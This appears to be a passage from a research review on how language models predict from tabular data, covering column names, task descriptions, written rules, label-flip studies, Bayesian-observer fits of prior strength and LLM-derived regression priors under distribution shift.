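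To see what knowledge the models used when given column names, the researchers enabled written reasoning and removed from the reasoning every word that already appeared in the prompt. With names, the remaining text contained many technical terms, such as "stiffness" and "failure" for structural engineering and "incisors" and "molars" for teeth. The median number of such terms per answer rose from 1.0 without names to 13.2 with all names for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 0.6 to 17.2 for Qwen3.5-397B. R² increased by 0.25 and 0.17, respectively.

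With names in the prompt, written reasoning raised R² in only 49 of 100 combinations of model and dataset, so the results don't show that writing out this knowledge improved the predictions. The models were limited to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and a higher limit might have given a different result. The written reasoning shows what the models associate with the names, but the gain in accuracy from the names appears with or without it.

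### Column names and task descriptions

A task description can supply some of the same knowledge. Grushina and colleagues varied names and description separately on 24 public datasets with yes/no labels. The scores below are AUCs without any example rows:

| Model | Neither | Names only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.606 | 0.653 | 0.608 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.579 | 0.637 | 0.624 | 0.711 |
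| Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.660 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.625 | 0.682 | 0.641 | 0.728 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.564 | 0.637 | 0.589 | 0.677 |

All but the smallest model did best with both the column names and the description. For GPT-4o-mini, names alone added 0.057 and the description alone added 0.016, but together they added 0.103, more than the sum of the separate gains. One plausible reason is that without a description, the prompt doesn't specify whether 1 means "diabetes" or "healthy", so the model can't infer which label high glucose should predict.

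The benefit is probably larger than these figures suggest. Grushina and colleagues replaced every AUC below 0.5 with one minus that AUC, reasoning that a user could reverse a ranking that is consistently backwards. A model that reverses the two classes therefore scores as well as one that ranks them correctly. Reversals are most likely when the prompt doesn't explain the label, so the replacement inflates the scores of prompts without a description.

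Example rows reduced the difference in scores between the full and bare prompts. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference fell from 0.103 with no rows to 0.047 with 16 and 0.032 with 64. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.137 to 0.036 and 0.026 at the same row counts. Based on bare-prompt scores calculated by subtracting these differences from the full-prompt scores, GPT-4o-mini needed about 16 rows in a bare prompt to match a full prompt with none, and Qwen3-14B needed between 8 and 16.

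AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, while R² also depends on their scale, so this result may not be as much better than the negative R² scores without example rows as it looks. If a squared correlation of 0.107 reflects a correct direction, it would correspond to an AUC of about 0.69 for two equally large classes with normally distributed scores. The two sets of results would then be close.

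Grushina and colleagues also report that partial context can be worse than none. With 64 example rows, GPT-4o-mini did better with neither column names nor a description than with only one of them. The evidence is thin because it comes from a chart without exact scores, the effect is clearest for one model, and at 64 rows even the prompt with both was only 0.032 ahead of the prompt with neither. With no example rows, names alone and description alone both beat the prompt with neither for all five models. In the datasets with numerical labels, names alone gave nearly the whole gain at five rows. A user with few rows therefore has good reason to include both, but little reason to delete real column names when no description is available.

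### Rules written into the prompt

Explicit rules are the most direct way to give a model domain knowledge. Grushina and colleagues tested them on artificial tables whose labels follow the rules, combining them with 16 example rows and a task description:

| Prompt contains | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o-mini | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 0.620 | 0.654 | 0.695 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
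| Rows and rules | 0.590 | 0.700 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.717 |
| Rows and description | 0.644 | 0.772 | 0.762 | 0.795 | 0.764 |
| Rules and description | 0.732 | 0.825 | 0.862 | 0.779 | 0.764 |
| All three | 0.714 | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.771 |

Adding a description to the example rows improved every model's score more than adding rules did. Adding rules without a description slightly lowered the scores of the smallest model and GLM-4.7-Flash. With rules and a description but no example rows, all five models reached a higher AUC than the 0.72 that TabPFN-3 Plus reached with 16 rows, though Qwen3-1.7B was only just above it.

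Grushina and colleagues conclude that rules can replace at most about 16 example rows, and that beyond this point more data helps more. This limit is a rough estimate at best. Part of their evidence is that two Qwen models did slightly better with rules and a description than with rules, a description and example rows. But this shows that adding rows didn't help those models, not that the rules had stopped being useful. When the prompt already had 16 rows and a description, adding the rules still raised the AUC by 0.057 to 0.081 for the three Qwen models and by 0.023 for GPT-4o-mini.

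The scores also show that the models applied the rules imperfectly. Each table has three rules, and a row is positive if any of them holds. A few lines of code applying these rules would score 1, whereas the best model scored 0.862. The models had to answer with only 0 or 1, so they could not check each condition in writing.

Grushina and colleagues point out that they have confirmed the benefit only for rules that agree with the model's prior knowledge. These tables don't test whether it extends to new information, such as a clinic's description of its own referral practice.

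### Names as a trigger for memory

Column names might also help by triggering recall of a table the model has memorised, in which case hiding them would remove the cue. Researchers can check for this with the usual contamination probes, or by measuring the effect of names on data the models cannot have seen.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, hid the column names in six datasets and gave DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5-72B no example rows. Hiding the names lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the average drop over all 24 was 20.1 percentage points. Two of the datasets appeared in July 2025, after the newest of these models, and another two consist of artificial records from 2025. The average drop on those four was almost the same, at 19.3 points, which is evidence against memory as the main explanation.

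These drops exaggerate the role of the column names, though, because Qiu and colleagues also replaced the label names with "Class 0" and "Class 1". On a two-class brain tumour dataset, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 89% to 34%. Guessing would give about 50% on balanced classes, so 34% suggests that the model may have partly separated the classes but attached the wrong number to each. Labelled example rows would have shown it which number belonged to which class.

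The datasets used by Ma and colleagues allow a better test, because the prompts included example rows and six of the datasets were released after the models were trained. On those six, with 100 rows and the true column names, the language models scored between 0.761 and 0.902, and the three best conventional methods scored between 0.828 and 0.851. However, these scores don't isolate the effect of the names.

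The results with neutral codes and five rows isolate the effect of feature names. Names raised the median R² on all six new datasets, by 0.011 to 0.368. They helped about as much on these datasets, where the models had no labels to remember, as on the other 14, with a median gain of 0.11 in both groups.

Six datasets is a small sample, and three of them are June 2026 records from bus and bike-share services that have published similar data for years. The other three contain new laboratory measurements and showed gains of 0.034, 0.048 and 0.368. But the median gain was 0.10 on another 11 datasets that had never been public before, eight from the researchers' own group and three from collaborators. Ma and colleagues still don't rule out contamination for any dataset outside the six.

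The results with shuffled names are further evidence against recall. Shuffling nearly eliminated the gain, even though the prompt still contained all the column names, the values and the correct name of the label, which are most of the cues a model could use to recognise the dataset. Memorisation may have contributed to some individual results, especially on the older public datasets that Grushina and colleagues used, but it is unlikely to explain the overall effect of names.

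### Better predictions and better features

These gains do not show that a model has switched from a spurious feature to a robust one, because Ma and colleagues took the query rows from the same datasets as the example rows. Column names can also raise R² without changing which columns the model uses, for instance by indicating the label's usual range or whether an effect is positive or negative.

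Column names can improve accuracy by drawing a model's attention to a spurious feature. For example, the heading "long-term glucose test ordered" would help a model find a column that predicts well only where doctors order the test because they suspect diabetes. Using that column would still raise accuracy on new patients from the same hospital.

None of the comparisons above includes a spurious column, meaning one that matches the labels in the example rows but not in the query rows. Researchers could add such a column and run every prompt with and without real column names, which would test both factors together. The closest existing test is the set of formula tasks by Ma and colleagues, in which the model can tell only from the names which of two inputs plays which role, but neither input is spurious.

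As a hypothetical example, suppose the planted column lowers R² from 0.00 to −0.40 in anonymised tables and from 0.35 to 0.30 in named ones. The loss would be 0.40 without names and 0.05 with them, and the difference of 0.35 would measure how much names protect against the planted column. If the loss were 0.40 in both, names would still raise R² by 0.35 with or without the planted column, but they would not protect against it.

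The heading of the planted column would have to vary too. Calling it "clinic site" tests whether domain knowledge helps a model reject an unlikely predictor, while calling it "long-term glucose test ordered" tests whether the same knowledge misleads it.

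## When examples and prior knowledge compete

In most real tables, the column names and the example rows suggest the same relation, so even if adding the names improves a model's predictions, that doesn't show which of the two it would follow if they disagreed. To test this, researchers have created such conflicts deliberately, first with the labels of short texts and more recently with columns of numbers. Another experiment from 2026 suggests that examples can make a model rely less on its knowledge even when the two agree.

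### Random and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models prompts with 16 labelled examples and replaced the labels with random ones. The models ranged from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, and the 26 datasets included sentiment analysis and question answering. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences often lowered them more, by 3 to 16 points for several models. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show what kind of text and labels the task uses, while the link between text and label comes from pretraining.

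Random labels are a weak test of this idea. With two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the evidence for the usual relation and for its reverse roughly cancels. A Bayesian learner that favoured the usual relation at first would still favour it afterwards.

Flipping every label is a harder test, because all the examples then contradict what the model knows. Wei and colleagues swapped the "positive" and "negative" labels on reviews, and flipped the labels in five other tasks, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would get 0%. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's best models. Small models hardly changed their answers, and no model in the original GPT-3 family fell clearly below 50%.

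Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override their prior knowledge, though training mattered as well as size. When the labels in the examples were flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models on the original labels fell to as little as 31%, while versions of the same models trained to follow instructions did not fall below chance. The extra training had made them less likely to follow examples that contradicted the usual meaning of the labels.

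In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disputed parts of both results. They measured the probabilities that LLaMA and Falcon models gave to each label, at every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Random labels nearly always made these probabilities worse on tasks the model could do at all. They suggested that Min and colleagues missed most of this effect because they measured only accuracy, stopped at 16 examples and used mostly small models.

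When the labels in the examples were flipped, even fairly small models predicted the flipped label better than chance, contrary to what Wei and colleagues had claimed. But the models stayed less certain than they were with ordinary labels, even when the prompt was full. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but stopped helping as examples accumulated. After equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, the models leaned towards whichever kind came last.

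All of these models are obsolete, but small open models still showed a similar pattern in 2025. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight film reviews with flipped labels as examples. The model labelled over 90% of reviews correctly without examples and followed the flipped labels about 52% of the time with the flipped examples, so eight examples cancelled the prior but did not reverse it. The paper's main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.

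Larger models still seem to be better at using examples that go against their training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text, with 2 to 235 billion parameters. Examples helped the models on images that conflicted with the answer their training favoured, and the larger models kept improving from 16 to 32 examples.

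Flipped labels, however, are an odd kind of conflict between examples and prior knowledge, because they redefine "negative" as "positive" rather than provide new information about the world. Someone working with tabular data is more likely to want to know whether the example rows can correct a model's prior assumption about how a column relates to the outcome.

### When only the names can decide

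The 25 formula tasks of Ma and colleagues test that belief directly. They come from seven fields, including fluid mechanics, geotechnics and electrical engineering, and each uses a textbook formula in which two inputs play different roles.

In the beam task, width and depth are equal in every example. If a beam 100 mm wide and 100 mm deep bends by 1 mm, a beam with 100 in the first column and 200 in the second should bend by 0.125 mm if the second column is the depth, and by 0.5 mm if it is the width. Both readings fit all the examples, so only the column names can show which is correct.

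The prompt described the setting (a slender beam with a load at its middle) but gave no formula. In the anonymised version, the columns were named "first geometric dimension" and "second geometric dimension". Each task had 20 sets of five examples. The five models from the experiments with column names answered without written reasoning.

A relation score of 1 means that the roles match those in the formula, and −1 means that they are reversed. For the beam, the median score was 0.95 with the correct names, 0.00 with neutral descriptions and −0.82 with the names swapped. Across all tasks, models and sets of examples, the score was higher with the correct names than with swapped ones in 92.1% of 2,500 pairs. In 68.6% of pairs, swapping the names changed the score from positive to negative.

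The models differed greatly in how accurately they used this knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were typically within 0.7% of the value the formula gave for the names in the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3.2's typically deviated by 56.2%. The swap moved DeepSeek-V3.2's score in the expected direction in only 375 of 500 pairs, compared with about 250 expected by chance.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can use domain knowledge to choose between two columns when the example rows do not settle the choice. The numbers in the prompt were identical in all three versions, so hints about scale or typical values could not have caused the difference. It is also a favourable case, because the formulas are standard and the prompt specifies the physical situation they apply to, whereas textbooks are much less likely to cover a clinic's referrals.

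### When the examples contradict the names

In 12 of the tasks, Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the inputs' names. In these, the two inputs had different values and the result followed the reversed formula. For instance, a beam labelled 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep would bend by 0.5 mm, as if its width and depth were swapped.

These are the median relation scores for the five models together. The last column is the prior weight calculated from the two scores beside it:

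| Contradicting examples out of five | Score without names | Score with names | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −0.68 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.86 | −0.24 | 0.33 |

When all five examples contradicted the names, the score reached only −0.24, compared with −0.86 without names. These five examples had about as much effect as 2.4 examples had without names.

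The models could evidently learn the reversed formula from five examples. Without names, Gemini 3 Flash learned it almost perfectly, scoring −0.99. With names and the same five examples, it scored 0.13, so its predictions still leaned slightly towards the roles the names implied.

Some beliefs were much harder to shift than others. The hardest to shift concerned the shear strength of soil, which equals the soil's cohesion plus about 0.36 times the pressure on it. If cohesion is 100 kPa and pressure is 200 kPa, the strength is about 173 kPa, while the reversed formula gives 236 kPa. The median score for this task stayed at 1.00 even when all five examples showed the reversed formula. At the other extreme, the prior weight was 0.17 for a formula that combines bending and twisting in a shaft. Ma and colleagues don't explain this range. The soil formula may be more common in text, but they did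 not measure how familiar each formula was.

### A Bayesian observer with two dials

To test whether the shift resembles Bayesian updating, Ma and colleagues fitted a simple observer to the scores. It considers two hypotheses, the formula that the names imply and its reverse. After *k* contradicting examples, the log odds for the named formula are

log odds = a − k·b

where *a* is the prior log odds and *b* is the weight of one contradicting example. If *p* is the resulting probability of the named formula, the predicted relation score is 2p − 1. Without names, *a* is zero. The weight *b* is the same with and without names, so the observer can describe the models well only if names change the prior and leave the reading of the evidence alone.

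The fit used a larger version of the experiment, in which up to all 20 examples contradicted the names. The table gives the median prior and the median factor by which each contradicting example changed the odds. The last column is calculated from these two medians and is only a rough guide, since each is taken over 12 different tasks.

| Model | Prior weight with five examples | Prior probability of the named formula | Factor per contradicting example | Examples needed for even odds |
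|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 92% | 1.52 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 90% | 1.35 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 81% | 1.58 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 72% | 1.22 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 60% | 1.07 | 6 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 made little use of either prior knowledge or the examples. It had by far the lowest prior weight, but each contradicting example hardly moved it, so by this calculation it needed as many examples as Gemini 3 Flash to reach even odds. GPT-5.2 needed the fewest, despite a fairly strong prior, because it gave each example the most weight.

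Ma and colleagues report that the observer described four of the five models well. When they fitted it only to prompts with up to five contradicting examples, it predicted how the prior weight would fall with 8, 12, 16 and 20 such examples. The correlations between predicted and observed values were between 0.870 and 0.997 for the four models. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the observer for any model.

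These checks are easier to pass than they sound, because each correlation rests on four points and any two falling curves will correlate strongly. The predictions for single tasks were often far off, with a typical error of 0.26 for GPT-5.2 and 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer also can't produce a score above 1, but the models reached 1.68 in a task about the height of a thrown ball before the prompt included any contradicting examples.

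The observer failed most clearly on DeepSeek-V3.2, where the correlation was −0.80 and each example had about 2.2 times as much weight on the log scale with names as without them. Names therefore did more than set a prior, and seem to have helped the model learn from the rows, even rows that contradicted them. The observer also failed to predict that, on soil shear strength, Claude Opus 4.5 would keep to the names however many of the 20 examples contradicted them.

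A good fit would also not mean the models weighed the evidence correctly. The numbers in these tasks contain no noise, and the two formulas give results that differ by at least a quarter, so one contradicting example should almost settle which formula applies. With the 10% label noise assumed for the diabetes table, each such example would change the odds by a factor of 9. The models behaved as if the factor were between 1.07 and 1.58. The prior and the factor are both free parameters in the fit, so it can describe a learner that updates in the right direction but far too slowly.

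The same arithmetic gives one possible interpretation of the results with flipped film reviews. If each example changes the odds by a factor of 9, a model that is undecided after eight flipped reviews must have started with odds of 43 million to 1. If the factor is 1.5, starting odds of 26 to 1 are enough. The second account is more believable because the model initially labelled only about nine in ten reviews correctly, though nobody has fitted the observer to those data.

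### Examples that agree with what the model knows

In the formula tasks, names lose influence when examples contradict them. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, found that examples reduced the influence of scientific knowledge even without contradicting it. They wrote 60 tasks, 12 each from economics, chemistry, physics, biology and geoscience. Every task gives measurements and asks for a quantity that follows from them by a textbook law. For example, a model sees a few temperatures of a cooling object and has to predict when it will reach 30°C. To answer, it must recall Newton's law of cooling, work out the room temperature and the cooling rate, and calculate the time.

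GPT-5.2 solved each task 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten examples, writing out its reasoning each time. The examples gave measurements and answers but no working. They followed the same law as the question, with different values, so they agreed with what the model already knew. The model didn't need them, because the question included enough measurements to find the answer.

GPT-4o then sorted the written solutions into derivations from a law, patterns fitted to the examples, and mixtures of the two. On a sample of 100, it agreed with human judges 96% of the time. The results by field were:

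| Field | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with ten | Change in points | Derivations without examples | Derivations with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | −15.7 | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | +0.2 | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | +1.3 | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | +13.3 | 85.7% | 65.7% |

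Derivations became less common in every field, by 6 to 20 points, while accuracy fell in some fields and rose in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also got worse at economics and better at geoscience when given examples. The sizes of the two effects depend heavily on a few tasks. Without the two most extreme tasks in each field, the loss in economics shrinks to 9.2 points and the gain in geoscience to 4.6.

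#### The Cournot case

One economics task is to find the consumer surplus in a Cournot market, where two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price P falls as the total quantity Q rises, following P = a − bQ, and each unit costs c to make. Consumer surplus is the total amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they paid.

In equilibrium each firm produces (a − c)/3b, so Q is 2(a − c)/3b. The surplus is a triangle with base Q and height a − P = bQ, so the triangle's area is ½bQ². Without examples, GPT-5.2 followed these steps and got the correct answer, 1,481.5.

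With ten examples, the model still derived the quantity correctly, as 66.7. It then took the examples with the nearest quantities, which had surpluses of 1,216.5 at 60 and 1,706.5 at 70, and interpolated linearly between them. This gave 1,544.8, about 4% too high.

The surplus depends on the slope b as well as the quantity, and each example came from a market with its own slope. If the quantities in the prompt are exact, the slopes were about 0.68 and 0.70 in the two neighbouring examples and 0.67 in the question. These differences explain most of the error, while drawing a straight line through a curve accounts for only about half a percent. The model treated quantity as if it alone determined the surplus, which was roughly true of the nearest examples but not in general. Over 50 trials, its accuracy on this task fell from 100% to 74%.

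#### When the examples helped

The opposite happened in geoscience. In one task, the model is given the time a particle takes to settle through a known depth of water and must calculate the new time after a "depth shift". Without examples, GPT-5.2 used the right law but subtracted the shift from the depth and got 66.6. With examples showing that the shift should be added, it got the correct answer, 197.7, and its accuracy on the task rose from 26% to 100%.

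Jang and colleagues say that such gains hide a loss of scientific reasoning, because the model fits a pattern instead of deriving the answer as it did before. That seems too harsh for this case, because the question was ambiguous and the examples served their purpose by clarifying it.

Their own counts support a milder reading. In geoscience, the number of correct answers in 600 trials rose by about 80. Most of that gain, about 65 answers, came from mixed solutions, which recall a law and adjust it to the examples. These solutions were right 74% of the time. Pure pattern fitting added only about 11 correct answers.

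A similar count shows that the switch away from derivation explains only part of the loss in economics. The remaining derivations were also less accurate, at 78.2% compared with 88.3% without examples. If their accuracy had not dropped, the overall loss would have been about half as large. The examples also harmed solutions that did not visibly use them, though it is unclear how.

#### Worked derivations and other remedies

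Examples with bare answers might lead a model to fit patterns because they contain no reasoning to imitate. As a control, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ten examples with complete derivations, each for a different task in the same field, so that it could not copy the steps. Accuracy in economics was 77.5%, above the 72.7% with bare answers but well below the 88.3% without examples. When the derivations were for the same task as the question, accuracy was at least 98.6% in every field, but the model then only had to copy the method.

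The control shows that written reasoning in the examples does not prevent the loss. The derivations used formulas that did not apply to the question, so the control can't separate the effect of the format from that of the content, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

Reminders in the prompt didn't work reliably either. Naming the correct law above the ten bare examples raised accuracy in geoscience from 68.7% to 77.9% but lowered it in economics from 72.7% to 67.9%. Telling the model not to fit patterns also lowered accuracy in economics, to 69.2%. Having the model state the law before it saw any examples worked best in economics, but recovered less than 3 points.

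### Is this Bayesian updating?

Ma and colleagues cite this experiment and consider the suppression of knowledge consistent with Bayesian updating, in which the prior matters less as examples accumulate. This fits their own results, where names helped less as more rows were added.

The Bayesian account can also explain the settling task. The model's prior was a wrong reading of the question, and the examples provided contradicting evidence that corrected it.

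The explanation doesn't work for the Cournot task. Suppose a learner gives 90% probability to the textbook law and 10% to some smooth trend. The law predicts the answer to every example exactly, while the trend predicts it only to within a few percent. The exact answers are therefore much more probable under the law, so each example raises the law's odds. After ten examples, a Bayesian learner would be more certain of the law and would have no reason to interpolate between two neighbouring examples. Evidence can replace a prior, but evidence that agrees with a correct prior should not make the predictions worse.

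The best test for such harm is the set of about 25 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved in all 50 trials without examples, since its knowledge and the examples certainly agreed there. With ten examples, accuracy stayed at 94% or higher on all but three of these tasks. It fell to 80% for the loss that a monopoly causes, to 74% for the Cournot surplus, and to 44% for a chemistry task based on the Nernst equation, which relates a battery's voltage to its chemical contents. These drops are too large to be chance, but the harm is concentrated in a few tasks.

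The effect of the number of examples is also evidence against gradual updating. In economics, one example lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 76.4%, and twenty lowered it only slightly more, to 74.2%. Since one example is weak evidence for any pattern, its presence may simply have led the model to answer by comparison.

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Jang and colleagues marked the Cournot answer wrong although it was only 4% off. Ma and colleagues scored their 20 datasets with R², which an error of that size would barely lower. A model that switches from exact calculation to interpolation can therefore lose many points under the first method and almost none under R². Ordinary tables seldom follow an exact law, so users are unlikely to see as large a drop as in economics.

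The two experiments also relied on different evidence. Ma and colleagues switched written reasoning off and inferred the model's beliefs from its predictions. Jang and colleagues' claim that derivations became rarer depends on what GPT-5.2 wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its answers. This doesn't affect the changes in accuracy. Jang and colleagues also measured probabilities in three small models from 2024. After ten examples, the probability of the correct answer fell to between 18% and 41% of its earlier value on average, while the answer that a linear regression on the examples would give became 4 to 17 times as probable.

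Another test replaced the scientific vocabulary with invented words but kept the mathematics. Without examples, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 2.5% in economics and to below 14% in the other fields. The model had recognised the law from words such as "demand" and "marginal cost", much as models recognise the role of a column from its name. With ten examples and no familiar words, accuracy in economics was 40.0%. The examples alone were therefore much less useful than knowledge of the law, yet they drew the model away from it.

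Bayesian updating describes fairly well what happens when names and rows conflict, provided that each row counts for much less than it should. It does not cover the cases where agreement makes a model worse. Those cases look more like the shortcuts in the experiments with planted cues, where a model used an easy match with the examples although it could have used a better rule.

### How strong should a prior be?

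A strong prior makes a model slow to adopt any pattern that contradicts it, whether the pattern is spurious or real. The example rows alone don't show which it is.

Two learners might both favour glucose over clinic site, one with odds of 19 to 1 and the other with odds of 3 to 1. Each patient who contradicts the glucose rule divides those odds by 1.5, about the factor the stronger models showed. After four such patients, the first learner still favours glucose at 3.8 to 1, while the second favours clinic site at 1.7 to 1. If the four patients were at the South clinic and had normal readings because of their medication, the first learner will do better in the rest of the country. If the laboratory's glucose meter has broken, the second learner's shift away from glucose reflects a real problem with the readings.

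In the formula tasks, models with strong priors made smaller errors when the examples fitted both readings. With 20 examples and no contradictions, the total error was 17% of the sum of the correct values for Gemini 3 Flash and 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When examples contradicted the names, the models with strong priors were the slowest to follow the examples. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest using a model with a smaller prior weight when the data may depart from established knowledge.

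However, a small prior weight is of little use if the model also ignores the examples, as DeepSeek-V3.2 largely did. A model that gives each example a lot of weight is a better choice. Among these five, that would be GPT-5.2, which had a fairly strong prior but also the largest response to each contradicting example.

Language models also resist surprising information outside tables. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites an earlier study that changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You to conflict with familiar physics. Language models kept acting on the familiar rules. The paper also cites evidence that models accept information that contradicts their beliefs when it is coherent but resist it when it is mixed. Example rows are often mixed in this sense, because most patients fit both features and only a few contradict the expected one.

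Users can crudely reduce a model's reliance on prior knowledge by removing the column names, but this also lowers accuracy when there are few rows.

Running the prompt both with and without names may be more useful. If the predictions differ by more than harmless rewording would cause, the names and the rows may support different predictions, and someone who knows how the data arose can look for the reason. In the diabetes table, that person might find the patients on medication or the broken meter.

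## Tests on a population unlike the examples

Column names lead language models to use relations they learned from text. Researchers need labelled rows from a new population to test whether those relations hold there. Most who have run such tests built the relations into an ordinary regression, instead of using the language model to make predictions, and scored the regression on people or places missing from the training rows.

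### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), label shift is a change in P(y), and concept shift is a change in P(y | x), where x stands for the columns and y for the label.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of rows | A model learns from patients with a blood glucose of at most 126 mg/dL, then has to predict for patients with any reading |
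| Label shift | How common each label is | 21% of the younger women in a table have diabetes, but 50% of the older ones do |
| Concept shift | The relation between columns and label | People with the same job, education and hours are likelier to earn over $50,000 in one US state than in another |

Label shift is the easiest to correct if it occurs alone, meaning that ill and healthy patients each look the same in both populations. In the example, the overall odds of diabetes rise from 0.27 to 0.98, so every patient's odds should rise by the same factor of 3.6. A predicted probability of 25% among the younger women should become about 55% among the older ones.

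Concept shift, a change in the relation between columns and label, seems to be the main problem in tables about people. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on census data from one US state and tested them on another, for 7,650 combinations of states and tasks. They attributed most of the loss of accuracy to concept shift and the rest to a different mix of people. The relation probably changes because tables omit things that matter, such as local wages. Knowing that education raises income is useful in every state, but it doesn't tell a model how large the effect is in a particular one.

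### Coefficients from a language model

In October 2026, Langseth and colleagues tested whether language models' beliefs about columns improve a regression on a shifted population. In each prompt, they described the task, the source population, and the meaning and typical range of every column, then asked for one plausible coefficient per column. The prompts contained no example rows and did not mention the target population.

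The researchers used GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without written reasoning, giving twelve variants. Each variant answered 50 times per dataset. The average answer for column *j* is its expected coefficient μ_j, and the standard deviation σ_j indicates how sure the model was. Newer models are now more capable than all six.

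The regression then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

L(β) + ½ λ (β − μ)ᵀ P (β − μ)

L(β) measures how badly the coefficients fit the source rows. The other term is a penalty that grows as the coefficients move away from the language model's values μ. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the matrix P distributes it over the columns. Ordinary ridge regression is the case where μ is zero and all columns get the same weight. Langseth and colleagues tried three versions with the language model's μ. The first weights all columns equally. The second weights each column by 1/σ_j², which keeps a coefficient closer to the model's value when that value is less uncertain. The third also accounts for how the coefficients varied together across the 50 answers.

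If the columns are uncorrelated and the label is a number, each coefficient is a weighted average of the estimate from the source rows and the language model's prior estimate. Suppose the estimates from the rows are 3 for clinic site and 1 for glucose, the language model's are 0 and 2, and the two are weighted equally. Both coefficients are then 1.5. Ridge regression would give 1.5 for clinic site and 0.5 for glucose, so the coefficient for clinic site would still be three times the one for glucose.

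Cross-validation on source rows set λ and selected the variant for each version of the regression. The researchers used the target rows only for scoring. These are the best average gains over a regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero:

| Dataset | Source | Target | Source rows | Best average gain on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing (house values) | Newer housing | Older housing | 284 | 7.9% lower squared error |
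| Cancer (death rates by county) | US South | Other US regions | 1,106 | 2.4% lower squared error |
| Heart Disease | Cleveland | Hungary and Switzerland | 242 | 12.4% lower log loss |
| Diabetes | Women up to 29 | Women over 29 | 316 | 3.5% lower log loss |
| Adult (income) | Private sector | Other sectors | 27,124 | None |

Log loss measures how good the predicted probabilities are and penalizes confident mistakes most. On Heart Disease, the language models' coefficients improved the probabilities but hardly changed the ranking of patients. On Diabetes, the gain in log loss could be due to chance, but the 1.8% gain in AUC probably isn't. Single runs varied widely. The method that beat ridge regression by an average of 7.9% on Boston Housing could have done anything from slightly worse to 19% better in a single run.

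Label shift also produced a large but false gain on Diabetes. When both models predicted diabetes above a probability of 50%, the informed regression led by 0.089 in F1, a score that combines the share of ill patients a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The lead disappeared when each model used the cut-off that worked best on source rows. The informed model had given higher probabilities, which suited a population where diabetes was more common.

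Weighting the expected coefficients by the language models' confidence helped on Boston Housing, where equal weights gave no gain. It hurt on Cancer, where equal weights worked best and weighting by confidence cut the gain to about 1%. For four of the eleven Boston columns, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same number all 50 times. That could reflect settled knowledge about housing or memory of a famous dataset, and Langseth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

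### Placebo priors

A regression might improve merely because the penalty pulls its coefficients towards moderate numbers. To test this, Langseth and colleagues made placebo priors, which keep the size of the language model's numbers but corrupt their content. One kind shuffles the expected coefficients among the columns, so glucose might get the number meant for blood pressure. The other flips signs at random, which can turn a risk factor into a protective one. They created 100 or 200 placebos of each kind for every regression version and dataset except Adult, where the prior had almost no influence, and retuned λ for each placebo.

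The real priors clearly beat the placebos in 20 of 24 comparisons, 10 of 12 for each kind. On Boston Housing, at most two of 200 placebos did as well as the real prior in any comparison, and on both regression datasets the typical placebo was worse than no prior. The benefit therefore depended on matching each effect to the right column. Similarly, column names stopped helping when researchers shuffled them.

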